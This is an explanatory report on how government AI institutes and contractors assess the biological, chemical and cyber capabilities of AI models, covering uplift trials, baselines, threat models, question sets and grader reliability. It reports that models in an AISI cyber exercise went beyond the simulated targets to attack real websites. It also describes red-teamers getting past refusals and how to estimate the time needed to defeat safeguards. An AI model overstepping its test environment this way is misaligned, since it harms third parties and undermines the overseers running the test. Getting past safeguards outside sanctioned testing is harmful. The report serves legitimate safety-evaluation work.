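# How government institutes and their contractors assess the dangerous capabilities of general-purpose AI models

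## What these assessments are and who carries them out

A dangerous-capability assessment tests whether a general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, could help someone cause serious harm. Government institutes have carried out these assessments since 2023, mainly on biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. Each one starts from the question of what a person could do with the model that they could not do without it.

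Most of the difficulty lies in establishing what people could do without the model. A model that explains how a disease spreads adds nothing if a library book explains it equally well. The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024) therefore framed the question as a comparison with existing tools such as internet search. It reasoned that a chatbot could make a difference because it can coach its user and help work out what went wrong. But it also noted that chatbots are often mistaken and may leave a novice, with little or no training in the field, worse off. The difference is usually called "uplift", meaning the change in what people achieve at a task when they have AI, compared with the tools they would otherwise use.

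Few assessments measure uplift directly, because that takes people, time and money. Most test the model alone, and the evaluators then have to infer from its score what a person might do with it. To do this, they need a threat model, which is a stated account of who might cause which harm, by what steps, and where AI could help.

### Two meanings of "baseline"

Evaluators use the word "baseline" in two ways that are easy to confuse. In 2024, the AI Safety Institute wrote that automated tests give "baseline indications" of a model's capabilities, meaning a broad, shallow first assessment that shows specialists what to examine more closely.

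The other meaning is the performance with which evaluators compare a result. A score of 60% on a biology test is impressive if trained biologists get 40% and unremarkable if they get 90%. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes comparisons of this kind with experts, with non-experts and with other leading models, depending on the threat model. (The institute changed its name in 2025; AISI is the abbreviation for both names.)

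The two most important human comparisons are the expert baseline, which is the score specialists reach on the same test as the model, and no-AI performance, which is how well people do a task without the model. They measure different things, since a model might outscore specialists on a test and still do little for a novice who does not know what to ask it. Both also depend on choices the evaluators make, which AISI lists as participants' internet access, time limits, incentives, attention checks and prior knowledge. Experts who are bored and have no incentive to try will score lower, which makes the model look better than it is.

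### The range of methods

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) lists the methods AISI uses, and the table includes those relevant to dangerous capabilities. The times are rough because they come from AISI's 2024 account, which gave them for tiers of testing rather than for individual methods.

| Method | A plain example | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Automated question set | The model answers open-ended biology questions, and a second model marks the answers against a scheme that specialists wrote | A few days; one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
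| Long-form task | The model writes a plan for a chemistry experiment | As above, where software does the marking |
| Agent task | The model works through a practice computer system to find a hidden piece of text | As above |
| Expert red-teaming | A specialist spends hours with the model, probing what it knows and trying to get past its refusals | One to two weeks for a limited exercise; several weeks for a full one |
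| Human uplift study | Non-experts attempt a harmless task, some with AI and some with only the internet | Several weeks |

Automated question sets take few resources to run, so they can cover many topics. For its 2025 report, AISI normally ran each task ten times on each model, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. These tests are unrealistic, since someone planning an attack would not use a chatbot by giving it exam questions. AISI warns against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

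In an agent task, the model takes many steps towards a goal instead of only answering questions. Evaluators connect it to a scaffold, which is software that supplies tools, a procedure for prompting the model and a way of recovering from errors. AISI often uses "capture the flag" exercises, borrowed from computer security training, which are simple to mark because the model succeeds only if it finds a hidden string of text (the flag).

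In red-teaming, experts use their own judgement to test a model. Those at the AI Security Institute (AISI) either take a model through the defined steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime, or give it a broad goal such as "make a lot of money" and see how far it gets. They also try to get past the model's refusals and filters. In its review of 2025, AISI reported that biosecurity exercises of this kind with OpenAI and Anthropic had found dozens of vulnerabilities. Red-teaming covers fewer subjects than automated testing, and experts usually try each scenario only once.

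Only the human uplift study tests the opening question directly with people. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes one such study, in which AISI tested whether non-experts with AI wrote workable laboratory plans more often than non-experts with the internet alone. The task has to be safe, so it is always a stand-in for the harm that worries the evaluators, who must show that it is a fair one. AISI also uses these studies to interpret its cheaper tests. If people begin to gain real help from models above a certain level, evaluators can use a question set to check whether new models reach that level instead of repeating the whole study for each one.

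In 2024, AISI planned to run these methods in order of effort, starting with quick automated tests. A worrying result would trigger closer testing by hand, and a large jump in capability would trigger full red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study. This is sensible, but a capability that the quick tests miss would not trigger the slower ones. AISI called that possibility an open scientific question and described the tiers as its "ideal end state", not a finished system.

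Time is shortest just before a model's release, so AISI designs and reviews its experiments, and even drafts the report of results, before it receives the model. It had also considered doing most of its testing on an earlier version that closely resembles the final one, but had not decided how similar the two must be.

### Control arms, randomisation, elicitation and safeguards

Four ideas recur in all of this work. Two of them concern people and come from medical trials.

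Suppose 100 volunteers attempt a laboratory task. Fifty of them, the AI arm, can use an AI model and the internet. The other fifty, the control arm, can use only the internet. The control arm shows how people do without the model. If 20 people in the AI arm succeed, we can't tell from that alone what effect the model had, because 20 people in the control arm may have succeeded too.

The comparison is fair only if the two groups were alike at the start. If volunteers could choose their group, the keen and technically confident might pick the AI group and do better for reasons unrelated to the model. Researchers prevent this by randomisation, which means assigning each person to a group by chance, so that skill and enthusiasm don't affect who gets the AI. The groups can still differ by chance, especially if they are small, and the statistical analysis has to allow for that.

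Elicitation is the attempt to get the best performance a model can give. Evaluators may reword the prompts, change the model's settings, give it software tools or train it further on the subject. If they do this poorly, the model looks less capable than it would be when used by someone determined, and AISI acknowledged in 2024 that it was far from claiming to draw out a model's best possible performance. Scores can also come out too high if evaluators tune a model on the same tasks they later use to test it, so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

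Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that developers put in place to limit harmful use. Assessors can test a model with safeguards on or off, and readers always need to know which. Tests with safeguards off measure what the model is capable of, while tests with them on measure what a user of the public product could get from it. A model can do alarmingly well with safeguards off and refuse nearly everything with them on, without either result being wrong.

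### The institutes and their access to models

The UK government launched the first institute of this kind, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 at the international summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* explains that the government does this work itself because tests that touch on national security require very sensitive knowledge, which only governments hold. In 2026, responsibility for the institute passed from the science ministry to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to that department's *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and developing and testing ways to reduce them. It had studied more than 30 advanced models by the end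 of 2025.

AISI tests models by agreement with their developers but does not license them. In 2024 it said that it was not a regulator, did not aim to declare any system "safe", and was not responsible for a company's decision to release a model. Eastern Eye likewise reported in August 2026 that the institute neither approves nor bans models.

The AI Security Institute's access to models depends on voluntary agreements with companies. Ian Hogarth wrote as the institute's chair in *Third progress report* (2024) that nine leading companies had agreed, around the time of the Bletchley summit, to let governments test their next models before and after release. The institute has since announced on its *Blog* voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026. Access was still voluntary at the end of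 November 2026, when the Prime Minister asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

What AISI needs from a developer goes well beyond an ordinary account. In 2024 it asked for:

- a "helpful only" version of the model, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests, alongside the version that the public will use;
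- the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and to train the model further;
- technical discussions with the company's own evaluators, including the results of their internal tests;
- enough time before release, and a promise that the company will not log the test questions.

AISI depends on the developer's consent, so it can request the items on this list but cannot require them. How many of them the developer granted therefore matters when AISI reports that a model failed a task.

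Testing with restrictions removed also carries risks. In July 2026, according to Eastern Eye, some models in an AISI cyber exercise targeted real websites instead of the simulated ones. The institute accepted that it should not have given them unrestricted internet access without closer supervision. It tightened its controls and suspended further tests of Mythos, the Anthropic model involved.

The American counterpart has changed its name twice. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name its work carried until the autumn of 2026. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". NIST, the federal standards agency that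 houses the centre, describes it in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial systems. In 2025 the Commerce Department also charged the centre with coordinating evaluations with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies.

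Here too, access comes through voluntary agreements. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reports three that the centre announced in May 2026. The centre is small for its task. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts its annual budget at about $10 million, roughly an eighth of AISI's. Its place in government may be changing. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October 2026 report that three of the centre's senior officials were to move to the White House.

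The EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The Act lets the Commission demand access to a model and evaluate it, whereas the British and American bodies have to ask for access.

Other countries have followed the British example. The OECD lists equivalent institutes in Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore, and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) adds Australia, which opened its centre in 2026. Many meet in an international network to compare methods. Some also test models together. For example, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July 2026.

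### Contractors, laboratories and independent groups

No institute employs every specialist it needs. By February 2024 AISI had partnerships with more than 20 outside organisations. One was Trail of Bits, a security company whose experts divided a cyberattack into stages and small tasks, then judged how well models handled each. AISI noted that the exercise did not measure how people performed without a model, which limited it to expert judgement about uplift.

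Reports often use the word "partner" for outside bodies that have quite different relationships with the governments that rely on them. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, has worked for AISI as a commissioned contractor, so the institute pays for the work and sets the question. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory in New Mexico, can provide working scientists and secure facilities for a test, but it is part of the state and not an outside check on it. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, is a collaborator that contributes its own expertise and tests to shared work.

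Active Site is an independent non-profit that runs its own trials of whether AI helps novices in the laboratory. Governments use the results but did not commission the trials. The AI Security Institute keeps the details of its methods confidential, partly so that nobody can game the tests, and says in its research agenda that it cannot publish their full scope. A trial that an independent group publishes in full therefore gives readers one of their few chances to check the design themselves.

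## Choosing the harm, the actor and the comparison

Evaluators have to decide what they are worried about before they write any test questions. "AI might help with biological weapons" is too vague to test. They need a scenario such as "AI might help someone with one college biology course and a few thousand dollars write a workable plan for a particular attack", from which they can work out whom to recruit, what to ask of those people and how to mark the results. They then have to find the step where such a person would normally get stuck, choose a safe task to stand in for it, and decide which tools the comparison group may use and which version of the model to test.

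### The harm and the actor

Amazon staff and weapons specialists from Nemesys Insights specified these choices in unusual detail for a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). In their scenarios, the attacker aims to cause at least 100 casualties or, in the nuclear case, to obtain and move nuclear material. The researchers divided each attack into stages and gave everyone working on the same type of weapon the same scenario. Participants only wrote plans, which specialists then graded.

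The study defined the actor just as precisely. For the biological tasks, participants had to have completed at least one college course in a subject such as microbiology, but not a major or minor in biology. The imagined attacker in that scenario had $7,500. The results therefore apply most directly to people with a little training and not much money, and a biology graduate might perform quite differently.

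Most developers describe the actor far more loosely. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) compared the safety policies of twelve AI companies. Magic, a coding company, specified a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining the terms, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no actor at all. Zhang points out that two companies can therefore both claim to have measured uplift for low-skilled attackers while having different people in mind and measuring from different baselines.

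Zhang proposes describing every actor by six attributes: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. Two of Zhang's examples could both be called "moderately capable", but they need different tests. The first is a radicalised microbiology researcher who works alone over several months, with a university laboratory but almost no money. This person already knows the subject, so Zhang would test whether the model helps with planning and would recruit people with doctoral-level training. The second is a group of five criminals with rented computer infrastructure, moderate funds and about a week. They know little about their target, so Zhang would test whether the model supplies that knowledge over several sessions.

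The tiers within each attribute are less precise than they look. For the time tiers, Zhang combined data on how long terrorists plan with data on how long hackers stay inside a network undetected, while acknowledging that these are different phases of an attack. The scheme is still useful because evaluators have to write down their assumptions to apply it.

### The limiting step and its safe stand-in

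An attack usually takes several steps, and a model's help matters most at the step where the attacker is most likely to fail. Suppose an attack has three steps, with chances of success of 90%, 90% and 5%. If success at one step doesn't affect the next, the overall chance of success is about 4%. A model that makes the first step certain to succeed raises the overall chance only to 4.5%, while one that doubles the chance at the last step to 10% raises it to about 8%.

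For biological weapons, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) says that technical execution during the building phase is often the main barrier. If that is right, a model could add a lot of danger by helping people correct mistakes in the lab, but may add little by suggesting ideas, even excellent ones. The main barrier also depends on the actor, since a trained microbiologist may lack equipment or money rather than skill. For this reason, *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tests for AI agents, recommends matching tasks to the separate steps on a pathway to harm, so that evaluators can estimate how a model would do on the whole pathway.

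No study can cover every pathway. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running trials of AI's effect on human performance. One interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on others. Readers can easily forget this when a report's headline is that a model "provided no uplift".

The choice of safe stand-in also limits what a result can show. The written plans that Gupta and colleagues collected cover much of an attack but don't show whether the people who wrote them could carry it out. Active Site used basic laboratory tasks that also occur in work with viruses. These tasks test practical skill, but only on the procedures chosen for the trial. An interviewee working on a cybersecurity trial told Paskov and colleagues that if the practice environment is unrealistic, the uplift measured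 in it hardly matters.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggests a way to check whether a safe task is a fair stand-in for a dangerous one. Evaluators would score each task on 18 features, such as complexity, expertise and the tools required, calculate how similar the two tasks are, and then test whether uplift on one predicts uplift on the other. In the paper's worked example, a safe protein-design task has a similarity of 0.78 to a dangerous planning task, which gives it an 88% chance of being a valid stand-in.

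That figure is not reassuring, because the numbers in the formula are illustrative and also give a 68% chance of validity to a stand-in with no similarity to the dangerous task. The standard for "valid" is also low. In the appendix, a stand-in needs a correlation of only 0.25 between uplift on the two tasks, which means that one explains about 6% of the variation in the other. The main text sets a stricter threshold of 25%. A deeper problem is that nobody can measure uplift on the dangerous task, so evaluators can only check whether one safe task predicts another and hope that the pattern holds for the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues present the scheme as a starting point, and for now the choice of stand-in rests on expert judgement.

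### The comparison and the model version

The no-AI comparison varies widely between studies. Paskov and colleagues found that some allow only basic internet search, while others provide human experts or alternative software. AI is also now part of many ordinary tools, so it is increasingly hard to say what a person would otherwise use.

It can be hard to decide whether to compare a new AI model with older models or with the internet alone. For example, if 10% of people succeed at a task with the internet alone, 18% with last year's model and 20% with the new one, the new model adds 10 percentage points compared with the internet but only 2 compared with last year's model. A company deciding whether to release the new model may reasonably care about the second figure. But if every release is compared only with the one before, a series of small increases can add up to a large one that no single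 assessment shows. One of the interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem. Evaluators can avoid it by also comparing every new model with the same baseline without AI.

The last choice is whether to test the model with safeguards on or off. Open-weight models should usually be tested with safeguards off, because anyone who downloads the model can remove them and the developer can't recall it. Zhang adds that elicitation effort should match the actor. A test of what an ordinary user could do might only vary the prompts, while a test of what an expert could do should include further training.

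When a model's safeguards are on, evaluators also count the time it takes to defeat them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a case in which evaluators estimate how long attackers would need to get past the model's refusals and how much time the model would then save them. If breaking the safeguards takes longer than the model saves, most attackers gain nothing by trying.

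### Which method answers which question

Four questions sound alike but need different tests.

| Question | Method | What evaluators still have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| What does the model know? | Question set | The attacker would know what to ask and could use the answer |
| What can it produce? | Long-form task | A plan that specialists rate highly would work in practice |
| What can it do alone? | Agent task | The practice environment is realistic, and the attacker could set up the agent |
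| What can a person do with it? | Human uplift study | The participants resemble the attackers, and the stand-in resembles the harm |

Expert red-teaming can explore the first three but rarely measures any of them precisely, since the result depends heavily on which experts take part.

Disagreements often come from treating an answer to one question as an answer to another. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) concluded from examples that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. Active Site's trial found that AI had no significant effect on whether novices completed its core laboratory tasks. Both findings can be true, because novices may be unable to follow good guidance.

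Agent tests need similar care. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents and found that the agents could begin to operate specialised biological software. They infer that this could lower the expertise an attacker needs, which is plausible, but they did not test people using the agents.

Cheap tests are most useful when a model fails them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes using capability tests mainly to argue that misuse is implausible because the model can't help. That argument is now harder to make in biology. In an account published by METR, which evaluates AI models, a researcher who worked on the Active Site trial points out that models outperform experts on most biology question sets.

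### Three ways to express uplift

Suppose 100 people attempt a task without AI and 10 succeed. Another 100 attempt it with AI and 20 succeed. There are three common ways to describe the change:

- **The difference** is the success rate with AI minus the rate without it: 20% − 10% = 10 percentage points.
- **The ratio**, or risk ratio, is the rate with AI divided by the rate without it: 20% ÷ 10% = 2.
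- **The odds ratio** compares odds, meaning successes divided by failures. The odds are 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25 with AI and 10 ÷ 90 = 0.11 without it, so the odds ratio is 2.25.

The difference is the most useful measure for estimating consequences, because it gives the number of extra successes, here 10 for every 100 people who try. The ratio is easy to grasp but doesn't show the baseline success rate. Researchers report odds ratios largely because logistic regression, a common statistical method, produces them, and readers often mistake them for ordinary ratios. The table shows how much the difference and the odds ratio can vary when the ratio is always 2.

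| Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 point | 2 | 2.02 |
| 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2 | 2.25 |
| 40% | 80% | 40 points | 2 | 6 |

A study also needs to set in advance how much uplift matters. Gupta and colleagues required a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the scale, so a rise from 10% to 20% in the estimated chance of success would be just large enough. They also required the improvement to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch with AI and when they revised an existing one. This second condition is questionable because an attacker needs only one way of using the model. If people gained a lot when writing plans from scratch, that would be worrying even if they saw no gain when revising.

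### Why the number of people who try matters

A trial measures how often people succeed when they try. It recruits a fixed number of participants and gives them the task, so it can't show whether AI would lead more people to attempt the real thing.

If ten people a year attempt the harmful act in the invented case, one would succeed on average without AI and two would succeed with it. If the model also makes the project look feasible to people who would never have started, and attempts rise to 30 a year, the average becomes six successes. That is six times the original figure, although a perfectly run trial would still give a ratio of 2. A model could also triple the harm without changing any person's chance of success, by tripling the number of attempts.

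*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes this effect by estimating four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the probability of success and the damage per attack. Current AI increased the estimated risk in seven of its nine scenarios, and all four quantities contributed to the increase across the set. The authors advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, which is sensible given how uncertain the estimates are. The four quantities are still a useful checklist for any trial result, because they show what the trial left out.

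### Novices or trained people?

The number of potential attackers is also the main reason for studying novices. Suppose that one person in a million would attempt a biological attack. The expected number of attackers would be 50 among 50 million people with no training in biology, and 0.1 among 100,000 trained biologists. A trained attacker would have to be 500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to cause the same number of successful attacks. Novices may also gain the most from a model's help, if lack of knowledge is what stops them.

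Those who would rather test trained people argue that a model could make such people dangerous well before it could take a beginner through the whole process. A trained person knows what to ask, notices when the model is wrong and may need help with only one or two steps. On this view, a policy that waits for novices to succeed would react too late. Trained people have also been implicated in past attacks. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had trained scientists, and the FBI concluded that an American biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

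A "trained" actor may be trained in a field other than weapons. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that experts in neighbouring disciplines may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. One example is a chemist who needs some microbiology. Such people outnumber specialists and are better prepared than novices, but Gupta and colleagues deliberately excluded everyone above their low-skill group.

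The timing argument is plausible but doesn't hold in every case. The cyber risk models showed no consistent difference in how much AI helped low-level and high-level attackers. Some experts may gain little because they could already do most of the work, and what they still lack may be materials or money, which an AI model can't supply.

There were also practical reasons to run novice trials first. In METR's account, the Active Site researcher says expert teams are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the work is new. Evaluators can check whether a novice has completed an established procedure, but if experts produce a novel design, other experts have to judge whether it would work, and building it to find out may be unacceptable. Expert studies also need stricter oversight. The researcher still wants pilot studies of expert uplift to begin now.

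Experts also differ from one another far more than novices do, which can obscure the effect of AI in a small trial. One solution is to have each expert do two similar tasks in random order, one with AI and one without, and compare their two results. Gupta and colleagues used a related design with non-experts, who wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. But no group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra day's work, a flaw that a trial of experts would need to avoid.

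Novice trials are still worth running, because untrained people are a large group and a real concern, and the results are easier to interpret. But finding no uplift among novices is very weak evidence about whether a model would help a laboratory scientist who lacks one skill or piece of knowledge, and governments should not use it to dismiss that risk.

### Should uplift be the core measure of safety?

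Vaccaro and colleagues argue that researchers should measure "harmful capability uplift", meaning uplift on harmful tasks. They say existing safety tests assess the model in isolation. Question sets score its answers, human raters judge its output as outside observers, and red-teamers often stop once they have obtained something harmful, without checking whether anyone could use it or could have found it with a search engine.

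They recommend testing people alone, the model alone and the two together. Testing the model alone is valuable but often omitted. Suppose people score 10 on a task, the model scores 60 and people using the model score 50. Uplift is fivefold, but the people have made the model's work worse. Someone who learned to let the model work unaided could score 60, so a trial that only compared people with and without the model would understate the danger.

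The case for measuring people directly is strong. According to METR, the Active Site result surprised most of the specialists and forecasters who had tried to predict it, and several lowered their estimates of current risk. They had not got that information from question sets alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues' main metric, the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it, often can't be used to compare different tasks, although they say it can. If 30% of people succeed without AI, the ratio can never exceed 3.3, even if everyone succeeds with AI. The ratio also depends on where a marking scale starts. An improvement from 2 to 4 on a scale of 0 to 10 gives a ratio of 2, but the same improvement on a scale of 1 to 11 runs from 3 to 5 and gives a ratio of 1.7.

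Their example of the smallest effect worth detecting, a ratio of 5, is too high, because the largest ratio in their table of earlier studies is 2.5. They recommend a 95% chance of detection. By a standard calculation, that requires about 30 people in each group for a rise from 10% to 50%, but about 325 for a rise from 10% to 20%. A trial with 30 people in each group would miss the smaller rise about four times in five. Choosing 5 is hard to reconcile with their sound principle that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm.

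They would also treat an infinite ratio, where nobody succeeds without AI and someone succeeds with it, as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest scrutiny. Such a ratio could easily occur by chance in a small study. If the true success rate without AI is 10%, a control group of eight people, the size used in one of the studies they list, will have no successes 43% of the time.

Human trials are also slow relative to model releases; four new frontier models appeared while Active Site was running its trial. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from question-set scores and saving human trials for spot checks and worrying cases. There are still few results from which to build a formula for that prediction, since only five of the nine entries in their table report a ratio. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also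 found that many biology tasks in the question sets no longer provide useful information, although the harder ones still do.

METR describes a more realistic arrangement, with trials perhaps twice a year to check whether the cheaper tests still predict what people can do. Reports of those trials should give each group's success rate and the difference between the rates, as well as any ratio. Vaccaro and colleagues already ask developers to publish separate scores for people, the model and the two together, and those scores are more useful than the ratio they put first.

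## Testing a model with expert-written questions

Question sets are usually the first test an institute runs on a new model, and most of the work comes before the model answers anything. Specialists write the questions and marking guidance, other people check both, and human experts take the test to provide a baseline. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, describes how AISI does this, based on several months of writing and marking such questions.

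### Writing the questions and the marking guidance

A useful question resembles one that the person in the threat model would ask, but Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen often saw writers produce exam questions. Exam questions are tidy, whereas a beginner's question may rest on a misunderstanding that the model has to detect, and a specialist's may combine two fields of research.

Take an invented and harmless example: "I want my baker's yeast to grow quickly, so I'm going to seal the flask to keep the oxygen in. What temperature should I use?" The writers might set this guidance:

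- **Correct:** the answer gives a suitable temperature and explains that sealing the flask will cut off the supply of oxygen.
- **Partly correct:** the answer does one of these things.
- **Wrong:** the answer does neither.

The guidance requires more than the question asks for, which is only a temperature. An expert who replied "about 30°C" would have answered the question but received half marks. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen advise writers to ask for everything the guidance requires, but adding "Is there anything wrong with my plan?" would prompt the model to look for a mistake. Writers have to decide whether to test the model's ability to spot the mistake or only its ability to explain it.

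Guidance can also contain too much detail. If the question is who the prime minister is, and the guidance gives both the name and the date of the election, a software grader may mark down an answer that gives only the name. AISI usually runs two or three rounds in which people or AI systems try the questions, and the writers then revise each question and its guidance together. Answers that are hard to grade show the writers where the guidance is unclear.

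The "partly correct" grade makes gradual progress visible. Suppose a new model gives nearly right answers to 50 questions that its predecessor got completely wrong. If graders marked every answer either right or wrong, the score would not change, and the next small improvement might look like a sudden leap.

Independent checking matters because experts make mistakes. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities. Developers would state who wrote the answer key and whether anyone else reviewed it. In the paper's example of good reporting, two more microbiologists check every question, and the evaluators discard five on which the microbiologists disagree. This makes the marking more reliable, but it may remove questions in areas where even specialists are unsure.

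### Multiple-choice and open-ended questions

Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but a model can get them right without knowing the answer. If it knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, it will score about 55%. It can score higher by ruling out unlikely options, or by noticing accidental patterns in how the writers worded the right ones. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which multiple-choice scores poorly predicted performance on open-ended questions.

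AISI therefore relies more on open-ended questions. Answers are typically 100 to 400 words long, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. The disadvantage is that a person or software has to judge the answers.

A compromise is to have the model select every correct option without telling it how many there are, which makes the answer much harder to guess. McCaslin and colleagues note that some test designers find this format harder for models than open-ended questions, where good writing can partly hide gaps in a model's knowledge. Developers also mix formats. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* lists tests with open-ended questions on laboratory work and closed-ended ones on knowledge relevant to biological risk.

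### Private questions and leakage

Companies train models on large amounts of text from the internet. If that text includes a test's questions and answers, the model may repeat an answer it could not have worked out. AISI keeps its biology and chemistry question sets private for this reason, and its writers try to avoid questions that a simple internet search would answer.

Evaluators can also look for leakage by comparing scores on public and private questions of similar difficulty. AISI did this with cyber challenges in 2024 and found that models performed about equally well on both, which suggested that leaked solutions did not explain the results.

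When test questions are kept private, outsiders can't check whether they are sensible or their answers correct. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers publish at least one example from each test, with sensitive parts removed, and say whether it is typical. An independent body can check and confirm the withheld details. This is a reasonable compromise, but readers still have to rely on that body's judgement for the rest of the questions.

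### Prompts, settings and refusals

The same model can get quite different scores depending on how evaluators run the test. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found that some models improve a lot when the prompt includes a few worked examples, while others are sensitive to "temperature", a setting that controls how random their answers are. AISI therefore tunes its approach for each model, using questions it keeps out of the final test.

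Ideally, AISI would repeat the test for each kind of user, with only the tools that user could obtain. In practice it runs the test once, with the widest range of tools and techniques it thinks might help, and so estimates what a highly skilled user could get from the model. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen call this a compromise. It is sensible for spotting danger early, but the score probably overstates what a novice would get.

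AISI also has the model answer each question several times, typically five, and averages the grades. The average can understate how useful the model is to someone who can recognise a right answer, which experts can do more often than novices. A model with a 20% chance of answering a question correctly would average 20%, but at least one of five independent attempts would be right 67% of the time.

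Comparisons can also be unfair when some models are tested with tools that others lack. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI lowered a published score for GPT-6 Astra, its main model, from 61.6% to 59.2%. The original test had allowed Astra to search the web, while the models it was compared with had been tested without web search. Even a correction this small can change which model ranks first.

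Refusals can have a much larger effect. In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations. It has the same weights (the internal numbers that determine how a model works) as Astra but refuses fewer questions. Infobae reports that on a test of biological risk knowledge, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and got 63.3% right, while Rosalind refused 9.4% and got 78.3% right. A reader who saw only the accuracy scores would think Rosalind knew far more.

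Dividing each score by the share of questions the model answered gives about 86% for Rosalind and 89% for Astra. The apparent gap disappears, though the calculation is rough because OpenAI scored the most common of 32 answers to each question. AISI often looks at both the share of all questions a model answered correctly and the share of attempted questions it answered correctly. The second measure can overstate the ability of a model that refuses the hardest questions.

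OpenAI cautiously counts every refusal as a correct answer, which gives Rosalind 85.0%, above the 80% that the company takes as a sign of high capability. A cleaner solution is to test a version that doesn't refuse, as SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* did with a model that SecureBio calls "railfree".

### Marking the answers

Experts can't read thousands of long answers every time a company has a new model, so AISI has a second model do most of the grading. The grader's prompt presents every answer as the work of a scientist, whether a person or a model wrote it. The grader must reason step by step, then choose one of four grades: "correct", "partly correct", "incorrect" or "no answer". It must not use facts from outside the guidance, but it should accept different wording for the same idea. If it is unclear whether an answer is a refusal, the grader chooses "no answer".

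AISI then checks the grader against experts, usually people with doctorates in the subject. It looks at whether the grader is unreliable, meaning that it often disagrees with the experts, and whether it is biased, for instance because it marks people more harshly than models. Bias is the worse problem when comparing models with experts, because an unreliable but unbiased grader at least treats both alike.

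Raw agreement between two graders can be misleading because they will sometimes agree by chance. Statisticians correct for this with measures such as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when graders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If there are two grades and each grader uses both equally often, a kappa of 0.52 means they agree 76% of the time, and 0.8 means 90%.

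AISI (2024) reported in May of that year that agreement was 0.52 between its software grader and human graders, and 0.8 among the human graders. The lower figure is less serious than it sounds, because the software and the human graders disagreed mainly over what counted as partly correct. The software marked correct fewer than 1% of the answers that the human graders had marked incorrect.

AISI has since improved its graders. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen report values of 0.75 to 0.90 for finished question sets on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha. This measure suits ordered grades because it can treat confusing "correct" with "incorrect" as a bigger error than confusing "correct" with "partly correct". Better prompts for the grader helped most. Having it grade each answer five times and taking the most common grade helped somewhat, but grading more than ten times added little.

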